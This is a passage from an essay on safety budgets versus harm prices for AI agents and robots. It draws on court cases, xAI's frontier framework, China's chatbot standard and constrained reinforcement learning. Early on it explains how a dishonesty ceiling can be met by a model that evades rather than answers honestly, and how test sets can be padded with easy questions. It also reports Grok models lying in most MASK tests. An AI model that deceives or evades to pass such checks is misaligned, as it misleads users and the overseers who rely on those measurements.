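MASK shows how much the definition can matter. A model can lie, answer honestly, or do neither, for example by evading the question. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an earlier model, Grok 2, lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14% and did neither in 23%. xAI's limit was a dishonesty rate below 50%. A model that lied 49% of the time and evaded the question the other 51% would meet that limit without ever answering honestly.

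The denominator is just as easy to adjust. The fast robot has eight collisions in 1,000 hours. If its owner also counts 3,000 hours it spent switched on in the depot, the rate falls to two per thousand hours and the robot meets its limit. A chatbot developer can do much the same by adding easy questions to a test.

Comparisons with humans depend on similar choices. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, so including them makes human drivers look more dangerous and the standard for a self-driving car easier to meet. Kalra and Paddock included them because self-driving cars might eventually replace some motorcycles or make the roads safer for motorcyclists.

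Many events are never counted. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles rise to 382 when unreported crashes are included. A self-driving car that records every bump could therefore look twice as dangerous as human drivers even if it is equally safe.

Companies sometimes deliberately withhold reports. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the economist Viscusi (2015) describes how General Motors told its officials to avoid the word "defect". In 2014 the company was fined $35 million, the maximum penalty, for failing to report a faulty ignition switch that had caused 13 documented deaths.

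A price on harm and a ceiling both depend on accurate counts. If the robot's sensors miss half its collisions, a penalty of 100 deliveries per recorded collision amounts to only 50 per actual collision. But a ceiling gives the company an extra motive to miscount if it must pass the audit to sell the robot. An auditor can reduce the problem by fixing in advance what counts as a collision and which denominator to use for the collision rate, and by comparing the company's records with insurance claims or hospital visits.

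### Checking outcomes and checking judgements

An auditor with good data can confirm that a robot has exactly two collisions per thousand hours, as its maker promised, but can't tell from that whether two was a reasonable number to allow, because a budget doesn't show what anyone gained from the harm the company allowed. The original robot and the one with better sensors both comply with a budget of two, although the last permitted collision gains far more deliveries for one than for the other. A badly programmed robot that had two collisions and made only 900 deliveries would also comply, even though the slow setting makes 1,000 deliveries with one collision.

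Unlike a safety budget, an exchange rate shows how heavily the company weighs harm but not how much harm to expect. If the company publishes a rate of 100 deliveries per collision, at $6 a delivery, people living nearby can see that it treats a collision as a $600 loss, and can object that this is too little. They can't work out from the rate how often the robot will hit them, because that also depends on its sensors and the state of the pavements.

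Checking that an agent follows a published rate is also harder than counting its collisions. If the robot runs fast, the auditor can show that it isn't following a rate of 100, because medium speed scores higher at that rate. One better policy is enough to refute the company's claim, but to confirm it the auditor would have to rule out every better policy, which for a realistic agent amounts to solving the training problem again.

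A stated price can still expose a bad judgement, as an old GM memo about fires in car fuel tanks did. Lawyers suing the company said that moving the tank away from the bumper would have cost $8.59 per car. The memo valued the lives at stake at about $2.20 per new car, so the change didn't seem worth making. But GM had priced each life at only $200,000. Viscusi repeated the calculation with $7 million, the figure economists were using by the time of the trial. Preventing 55 deaths a year among five million new cars was then worth

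55 × $7 million / 5 million = $77 per car,

about nine times what the change would have cost. If GM had merely kept deaths below some ceiling, nobody could have found this mistake in its records.

### What juries do with a stated price

The memo also hurt GM badly. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered the company to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu were severely burned. According to Viscusi in *Corporate risk analysis*, the award arose partly because GM had analysed the risk of fire and the cost of reducing it. In an earlier case, a jury had awarded $250 million against Chrysler over a minivan's rear-door latch. Chrysler had considered a new part that would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling, and decided that the risk didn't justify it.

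GM had used a price that was far too low, so perhaps the jury was punishing bad analysis. To find out whether a better analysis would have protected a company better, Viscusi ran two experiments with almost 700 people eligible for jury service. Each read about a carmaker that had decided against changing a car's electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per death. The victims' families had already received $800,000 in compensation. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision.

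| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis pricing a life at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis pricing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No fewer | $10 million |
| Analysis that the company said it never used (second experiment) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an account of how similar ones had improved safety (second experiment) | 76% | $1 million |

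The company that used the government's price received the heaviest punishment. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the company's price as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message.

The comparison with no analysis is harder to interpret than it looks, because the company in that version thought there might be some risk but didn't believe it was significant. A company that has calculated the expected deaths knows about them, and people may punish it for going ahead, whatever price it used. This can't explain why, of the two companies that had done the calculation (the second and third rows), the one with the higher price paid nearly three times as much. The participants also answered a survey, whereas a real jury hears both sides and deliberates. Still, the results fit the GM and Chrysler verdicts. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*,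 a reply to the first experiment, MacCoun thought the results should surprise nobody after the outcry over the Ford Pinto, which Ford had declined to make safer for $11 per car.

Companies therefore have a reason not to write prices down, and Viscusi thinks they have learned not to. Carmakers produced detailed analyses of safety and cost in the 1970s and 1980s, but GM's 315-page investigation of the ignition switch mentioned no such study. Companies may still do these analyses and keep them secret. Viscusi proposes legal protection for companies that follow the government's method and use its price of a life. If an analysis showed that a safety measure wasn't worth its cost, the company could use the analysis in its defence, but the people suing couldn't introduce it as evidence. A company that found a measure worthwhile and still left it out would get no protection.

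These experiments don't show that a company with a budget would fare better in court, because no participant read about a company that had set a ceiling on deaths. A budget may help because it doesn't weigh money against deaths. But a company that budgets for two injuries has also admitted in writing that it expects some. Government agencies seem to find such admissions uncomfortable too. Viscusi observes that they promise "safe" food, when they could more accurately say that they hope to keep deaths from food-related illness under 3,000 a year.

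### Ceilings in current AI rules

When OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, it hoped that governments might one day use measurements of this kind to set safety standards. A few rules and company policies now set numerical limits, mostly on how models answer test questions.

Since November 2025, China has had a national standard for chatbots and other services that generate content. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. It also bars developers from training on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, so a developer can't comply by having it refuse everything. According to Tech Jack Solutions, assessors test the 90% rule with 1,000 questions. They ask another 300,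 and the model must refuse at least 95% of those. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators can make it binding in practice by using it in their own assessments.

An auditor can check the 90% rule fairly well. A model with problems in 12% of its answers would pass a 1,000-question test only about 3% of the time. A much stricter ceiling would need a much larger test, because even 1,000 clean answers show only that the rate is below about 0.3%. The result also depends heavily on the questions. The standard describes question banks that can draw out risky answers, and a 10% failure rate on those could mean a far lower rate in everyday use.

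California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. This sets a threshold for the size of the harm but no limit on its probability, so it isn't a safety budget. An auditor could count the victims after an incident, but people could still disagree beforehand about whether a risk was "material".

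xAI set itself two ceilings in August 2025. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest in fewer than half of its MASK tests. A week later it announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out the breach. xAI had argued that the result wasn't a serious concern for a model that few people would use as a general assistant, but its framework made no exception for coding models. So a published ceiling did let an outsider show that a company had broken its word, as Ramirez and colleagues would expect, though the company released the model all the same.

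Outsiders could check much less about the other ceiling. The restricted questions came from xAI's internal test set, and the blog post criticized xAI for not reporting whether it had stayed under the ceiling. xAI also hadn't specified whether the ceiling applied when users tried to trick the model into answering.

In December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) still contained both ceilings. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, contains neither. The company still promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but the decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

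Anyone who compares the two versions can see the change, which supports the claim that loosening a published level is visible. Dropping the numbers isn't necessarily worse, since the blog post had called them nearly meaningless and a broad review of the evidence could be more informative than MASK. But the critic who caught the 71.9% needed only the framework and the model's published results, while someone disputing an overall judgement would need the evidence behind it and some idea of how xAI had weighed it.

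## Setting a budget and reporting its price

A company could publish both its safety budget and the exchange rate it implies, since readers need the budget to know how much harm to expect and the rate to know what the company gained by allowing it. The designer would set a budget, find the agent's best policy within it, check the resulting rate, and change the budget if the rate seemed wrong. Engineers worked out a procedure for this in the 1970s, and reinforcement learning researchers have since automated part of it.

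### Asking whether the trade is worth making

The surrogate worth trade-off method dates from 1974, when two American engineers proposed it for planning water resources. The same pair, Haimes and Hall (1975), soon applied it to water quality. It has four steps:

1. Choose one objective to maximise and put a ceiling on each of the others.
2. Solve the problem and note the multiplier for each ceiling.
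3. Show the decision maker the results and the implied rates, and ask whether they would accept a little more harm at that rate.
4. Change the ceilings and repeat until the decision maker has no preference either way.

The decision maker answers with a score from −10 to +10, called the surrogate worth. A positive score means the gain is worth more than the extra harm, a negative score means it is worth less, and zero means the two balance. Only the order of the scores matters, so the decision maker doesn't have to explain the difference between +6 and +7.

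For the delivery robot, an invented designer might answer like this:

| Budget (collisions per 1,000 hours) | Deliveries | Implied rate (deliveries per collision) | Designer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 | +9 |
| 1.5 | 1,100 | 200 | +3 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 200 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1,300 | 200 | −2 |
| 5 | 1,480 | 40 | −8 |

The three middle budgets have the same implied rate but get different scores, because this designer minds each further collision more than the last. The question therefore has to include the current numbers of deliveries and collisions as well as the rate. A designer who always valued a collision at 100 deliveries would give positive scores below three collisions and negative scores above three, and would stop at three without giving a score of zero.

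The method also works for designers who can give only a range. A designer who thinks a collision is worth between 60 and 300 deliveries can say that accepting one for 1,000 deliveries is a good trade and accepting one for 40 is a bad trade. Those two answers place the budget between one and three collisions. The designer can't say whether 200 deliveries would be a good trade, so the method narrows the choice of budget but doesn't settle it.

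Judging a rate is easier than inventing one, but it has its own biases. People gave lives more weight when they chose between road safety programmes than when they filled in a missing cost. The surrogate worth question is closer to a choice, so it may lead to stricter budgets than asking the designer to name a rate. The rate on the screen could also influence the designer's answer, as the first number people are given often does.

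#### Boston's sewage

Lindsay, Perlack and Willis, in *Decisions with Competing Objectives*, tried the method on a decision Boston faced in the 1970s. Each year the city had to dump 96,000 dry tons of sewage sludge at sea, burn it or spread it on land. The researchers wanted to keep down cost, expected environmental damage (measured on an index), and uncertainty about that damage.

They solved the problem for 36 combinations of ceilings. In the first solution, Boston would spread 21,000 tons on land and burn the rest, at a net cost of about $3.9 million. Accepting one more unit of expected damage would save $615, and accepting one more unit of uncertainty would save about $110,000.

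Three people acting as decision makers then scored these trades. They saw the costs, the damage and the implied rates, but not how much sludge went where, so they couldn't favour a disposal method for its own sake. A statistical fit to each person's scores estimated where both scores would be zero.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net cost | $3.72 million | $3.77 million | $3.73 million |
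| Expected damage (index) | 48.95 | 47.30 | 48.60 |
| Implied price of a unit of damage | $15,779 | $11,435 | $14,511 |
| Implied price of a unit of uncertainty | $27,908 | $51,403 | $34,764 |

The three participants preferred levels of damage within 4% of each other, on a curve that ran from about 43 to 94, but the highest implied price of uncertainty was 84% above the lowest. They could have agreed on a budget much more easily than on a price. A proponent of budgets could take that as support, while a critic could reply that the agreement hid a real difference in values. Lindsay and colleagues call their results illustrative because of problems with the data, and three people playing a role can't show how officials would answer.

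### What the method requires

In a 1975 review, Cohon and Marks judged such methods by whether a computer could carry them out, whether they put numbers on the trade-offs, and whether they gave people enough information to decide. According to Shamir (1983), Cohon and Marks recommended the surrogate worth method, along with simpler methods that vary only ceilings or only weights. The sludge problem took little computing, since it had three quantities to choose and a few equations. For a trained agent, each of the 36 solutions could require a separate training run.

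Designers can save training runs by training a single system that covers many budgets. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that learns a set of policies satisfying a constraint, for cases where the designer doesn't know the exact limit beforehand. The designer can then compare finished policies instead of training a new one for each limit.

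The slope is also harder to measure than the curve. Suppose each trained robot's measured deliveries vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20. The true difference between budgets of 1.9 and 2.1 is 40 deliveries, but the measured difference has a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²), or about 28. The estimated rate could therefore easily be from 60 to 340 deliveries per collision.

Comparing budgets further apart reduces the error. With budgets of 1 and 3, the estimate would usually fall between about 186 and 214. But if the budgets are too far apart, the estimate averages over changes in the rate. Budgets of 1 and 5 give an average of 120 deliveries per collision, a rate that doesn't apply to any small change between them. Using the training program's multiplier as the estimate takes less computation, but the multiplier can drift during a run, as Han's did. A designer should therefore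 see a range of rates, and the company should publish that range.

Finally, someone has to be willing to answer. A person who thinks no number of parcels could justify a collision will answer −10 every time, and the robot will stay parked. Others may have an opinion but not want it recorded. If a company records that it saw a rate of 200 deliveries per collision and answered +3, it has created the kind of document that angered the jury in the GM case.

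### Letting training loosen the budget

Resilient constrained reinforcement learning asks for the designer's judgement before training instead of during it. The designer states a starting budget *d* and a cost *h*(*x*) for loosening it by *x*. Training then chooses the policy and the loosening together:

maximise R(π) − *h*(*x*), subject to C(π) ≤ *d* + *x*.

Ding and colleagues borrowed the word "resilient" from ecology, where it describes systems that adapt to disruption. As the budget grows, each further unit of harm adds less reward, because the trade-off curve flattens. Meanwhile, the designer chooses *h* so that each further unit of loosening costs at least as much as the one before. Loosening stops where the two match:

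*h*′(*x*) = λ,

where *h*′(*x*) is the cost of a little more loosening and λ is the multiplier at the loosened budget. Ding and colleagues proved that such a point always exists, and that there is only one if the marginal cost keeps rising.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with a budget of 1 and *h*(*x*) = 100*x*², measured in deliveries. Between one collision and three, each extra collision allows 200 more deliveries, so the quantity to maximise is

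1,000 + 200*x* − 100*x*².

It is highest at *x* = 1, where the marginal cost, 200*x*, equals 200. The budget is then 2 and the robot makes 1,200 deliveries, which leaves 1,100 after subtracting the cost of loosening. Keeping the budget at 1 or raising it to 3 would leave 1,000.

By writing *h*, the designer implicitly set a schedule of exchange rates for extra harm: 100 deliveries per collision when the budget reaches 1.5, 200 when it reaches 2, and 400 when it reaches 3. Someone who can't state an exchange rate will find *h* no easier to state. The only advantage is that the rate can rise with the amount of harm, which a fixed penalty doesn't allow.

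*Resilient Constrained Learning*, the earlier paper that introduced the idea for ordinary machine learning, makes explicit that a fixed penalty and a fixed budget are special cases of one method. If *h* is a straight line, such as 100*x*, the method is equivalent to a fixed penalty of 100, as long as harm doesn't fall below the starting budget. If loosening the budget carries no penalty, there is no constraint, and if the penalty is infinite, the budget stays where the designer put it.

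The choice of *h* matters most when conditions change. The table compares collisions under three rules, using the variations on the robot from earlier.

| Conditions | Fixed budget of 2 | Fixed rate of 100 | Starting budget of 1, *h* = 100*x*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Better sensors | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Icy pavements | 2 | 4.5 | 1.67 |
| Quicker loading | 2 | 3 | 3 |

With better sensors, the loosened budget tightens from 2 collisions to 1.5, so the improvement makes people safer instead of only making the robot faster. On ice, each extra collision allows fewer extra deliveries, so the budget tightens again, whereas the fixed rate lets collisions rise to 4.5. But when quicker loading doubles deliveries, the budget loosens to 3, so people on the pavement would face 50% more collisions because of a change in the warehouse. They might reasonably object, since nobody could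 promise them a particular number in advance.

#### How training finds the balance

The algorithm needs only one more step than ordinary training with a multiplier. In each round, the program:

- improves the policy at the current multiplier
- loosens the budget if the multiplier is above the marginal cost of loosening, and tightens it if the multiplier is below
- raises the multiplier if harm exceeds the current budget, and lowers it if harm is under.

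With some cost functions, the program doesn't have to search for the best loosening. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) shows that if *h*(*x*) is (β/2)*x*², the best loosening is λ/β. The robot's 100*x*² corresponds to a β of 200, so the multiplier of 200 gives a loosening of one collision. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that using a straight-line cost is equivalent to capping the multiplier. With a cap of 100, training would never give up more than 100 deliveries to avoid a collision.

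Ding and colleagues proved that their basic algorithm gets close to the right answer on average over many rounds, though individual rounds can swing back and forth. They also gave a version that damps the swings, so its final policy is close to the best one under stronger assumptions.

They tested both versions on three small simulated problems, each starting with a requirement the agent couldn't meet. In a randomly generated problem with 20 situations and five actions, they demanded a score of at least 8 when the highest possible was 5.56. The damped version settled with all three penalties they tried for loosening the requirement, but the basic one kept swinging when the penalty was very small.

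The other two problems were based on Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' patrolling agent. The agent was in effect required to spend 70% of its time at one place and 75% at another, with earlier steps counting for more, while spending as much time as possible at a third. Both algorithms loosened one requirement more than the other. On a larger map with 100 positions, an agent trained without loosening the requirements never watched the third area, while the resilient agent divided its time among all three.

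These experiments show that the method can relax requirements that are impossible to meet together until they can be met, but not that it finds an acceptable level of harm. Ding and colleagues chose the relaxation costs themselves, to show how the results vary, and didn't ask anyone how bad it would be to break a requirement. They left neural networks and learning from samples to later work, though most real agents need both.

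#### Who bears the loosening

The method loosens a limit most where meeting it means giving up the most reward. In one experiment in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, many users trained a shared image classifier without pooling their data, with the requirement that no user's error be much above the average. This was harder to achieve for users with a higher share of the rarer kinds of image, so the method allowed their error to be further above the average.

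The paper ranked users by accuracy and compared each rank with the same rank under fixed limits. On one set of clothing images, accuracy rose at 92% of the ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points, and fell by as much as 23.3 points at others. The paper describes this as intended, since a few hard cases would otherwise lower everyone else's accuracy. Whether that is acceptable depends on the limit's purpose. If the limit is meant to protect the users whom the system serves worst, loosening it for them defeats that purpose.

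The same problem arises at the two delivery sites. If each starts with a budget of 1 and the same *h*, the limit rises to 2 for the original robot and to 1.5 for the robot with better sensors. People near the original robot get less protection because that robot is harder to make safe.

#### Later versions

*Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) used the method to loosen limits on forecasting errors. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) applied it to language models, with separate limits for each prompt. They required the model to give a high probability to refusing each harmful request and a low probability to refusing each harmless one, rather than limiting the average across prompts. Each prompt had its own multiplier, and its limit could be loosened for a penalty of β times the square of the amount.

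They trained a model with seven billion parameters to stay close to a helpful but unsafe one while meeting these requirements. A separate program then judged its answers to a set of test prompts.

| Price of loosening (β) | Answers judged harmless | Distance from the helpful model |
|---|---|---|
| No loosening allowed | 96% | 0.20 |
| 20 | 77% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.087 |

The distance measures how far the model's answers to ordinary requests have moved from those of the helpful model, so lower is better. Halving β from 20 to 10 reduced the share of harmless answers by 17 percentage points. Few developers could have predicted that drop, or explained what a β of 10 means, because β multiplies the square of a shortfall in probability. Hounie and colleagues describe β as a setting to tune. A designer who tunes it avoids choosing an exact ceiling but still faces the difficulty that proponents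 of ceilings complained about.

A designer could avoid this by writing *h* in natural units, as with the robot, and by checking the level and rate that training settles on before accepting either. This check in effect adds the engineers' 1974 question to the end of the automated method.

### Doctors who move along the curve

Radiotherapy planners have used trade-off curves on real cases for years. They must deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing the organs around it. In conventional planning, they give each goal a weight, have a program compute a plan, check the doses, and adjust the weights until the plan is acceptable, much as designers tune penalties.

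*Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (Craft, 2013) reviews an alternative called Pareto surface navigation. The software first computes a set of plans, none of which can be improved on one aim without doing worse on another. The planner or doctor then moves through them, watching how the dose to one organ rises as the dose to another falls, without having to choose a weight or fix every ceiling in advance. The software blends the computed plans to produce the ones in between, which works because radiation doses add up. Each patient receives the blended dose, whereas the robot's mixture of speeds meets its budget only on average.

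Navigation can save planners a lot of time. *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* compared the two approaches for stomach cancer. Planners spent a median of 37.3 minutes working on a plan with navigation and 90.8 minutes without. Both sets of plans met the clinical requirements. The navigated plans spared healthy tissue better but spread the dose less evenly over the target.

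In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, two doctors also compared navigated plans for nine patients with the clinic's approved plans, without knowing which was which. Both preferred the navigated plan in all nine cases, and the tumours received equivalent coverage. The two sets came from different commercial programs, though, so some of the advantage may have come from the software rather than the navigation.

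Navigation may also need less expertise than tuning weights. Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment*, had novices plan treatments for 20 patients with head and neck cancer, and two specialists rated the plans without knowing who had made them. The novices did well, as the title indicates. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, let doctors do the navigating, using the cases of 12 brain and 10 prostate patients.

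These results are good evidence that people can use a trade-off curve, and that seeing one works better than guessing weights. They are weaker evidence about values, because none of these comparisons tested whether a doctor would pick the same point a month later. Radiotherapy also has an advantage that few AI developers share. Physicists can accurately calculate a plan's dose before anyone is treated, so the software can produce the whole curve without exposing a patient to any of the rejected plans.

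### Prices that governments derive from targets

A government that has set a target can also calculate the price that target implies and use it in other decisions. Britain did this with carbon dioxide. Until July 2009, officials valued a tonne by the damage it was expected to do. The Department of Energy and Climate Change then switched to valuing it by the cost of meeting the country's emission targets, partly because estimates of the damage varied widely.

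The new method produced two prices because Britain had two sets of limits. For 2020, the central price was £25 a tonne for emissions covered by the European trading scheme, such as those from power stations, and £60 for most others, such as those from cars and home boilers. The £60 price had a range of £30 to £90. A tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from, so Britain had the two-robot problem. The department planned for the prices to meet at £70 in 2030.

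Economists object that a price derived from a target can't show whether the target is right. Tightening the delivery robot's budget from 2 to 0.5 raises the implied rate from 200 deliveries per collision to 1,000. A designer who took 1,000 as the value of a collision would conclude that the tighter budget was justified, but the same reasoning would justify almost any budget. Defenders of the British method can answer that it is meant to find the cheapest way to meet a target that Parliament has already set. An implied rate is sound for that purpose, but deciding whether to keep the target takes separate evidence about the harm.

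In England's health service, by contrast, officials state a price even though a fixed budget already implies one. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the service on which treatments to pay for. For many years it generally accepted treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year, or year of life in full health. Because the service's budget is limited, money for a new drug comes out of other patients' care. The price implied by the budget is therefore what it costs the service to produce one more healthy year with the care it already provides.

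In 2015 a team led by economists at the University of York estimated that rate at about £13,000 by comparing spending and death rates across local areas in 2008. By that estimate, a drug approved at £30,000 per healthy year takes about 2.3 healthy years from other patients for each one it adds. Other economists dispute the figure, which relies on assumptions about how spending affects illness as well as death.

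In December 2025 the government agreed to raise NICE's range to £25,000–£35,000, as part of a deal with the United States on medicines and tariffs. Adjusted for general inflation since 2008, the York estimate would be roughly £20,000, still below the new range. The government had reasons besides patients' health, including exports and investment by drug companies. But because economists had estimated the rate that the budget implies, critics could estimate how much health other patients might lose under the higher threshold.
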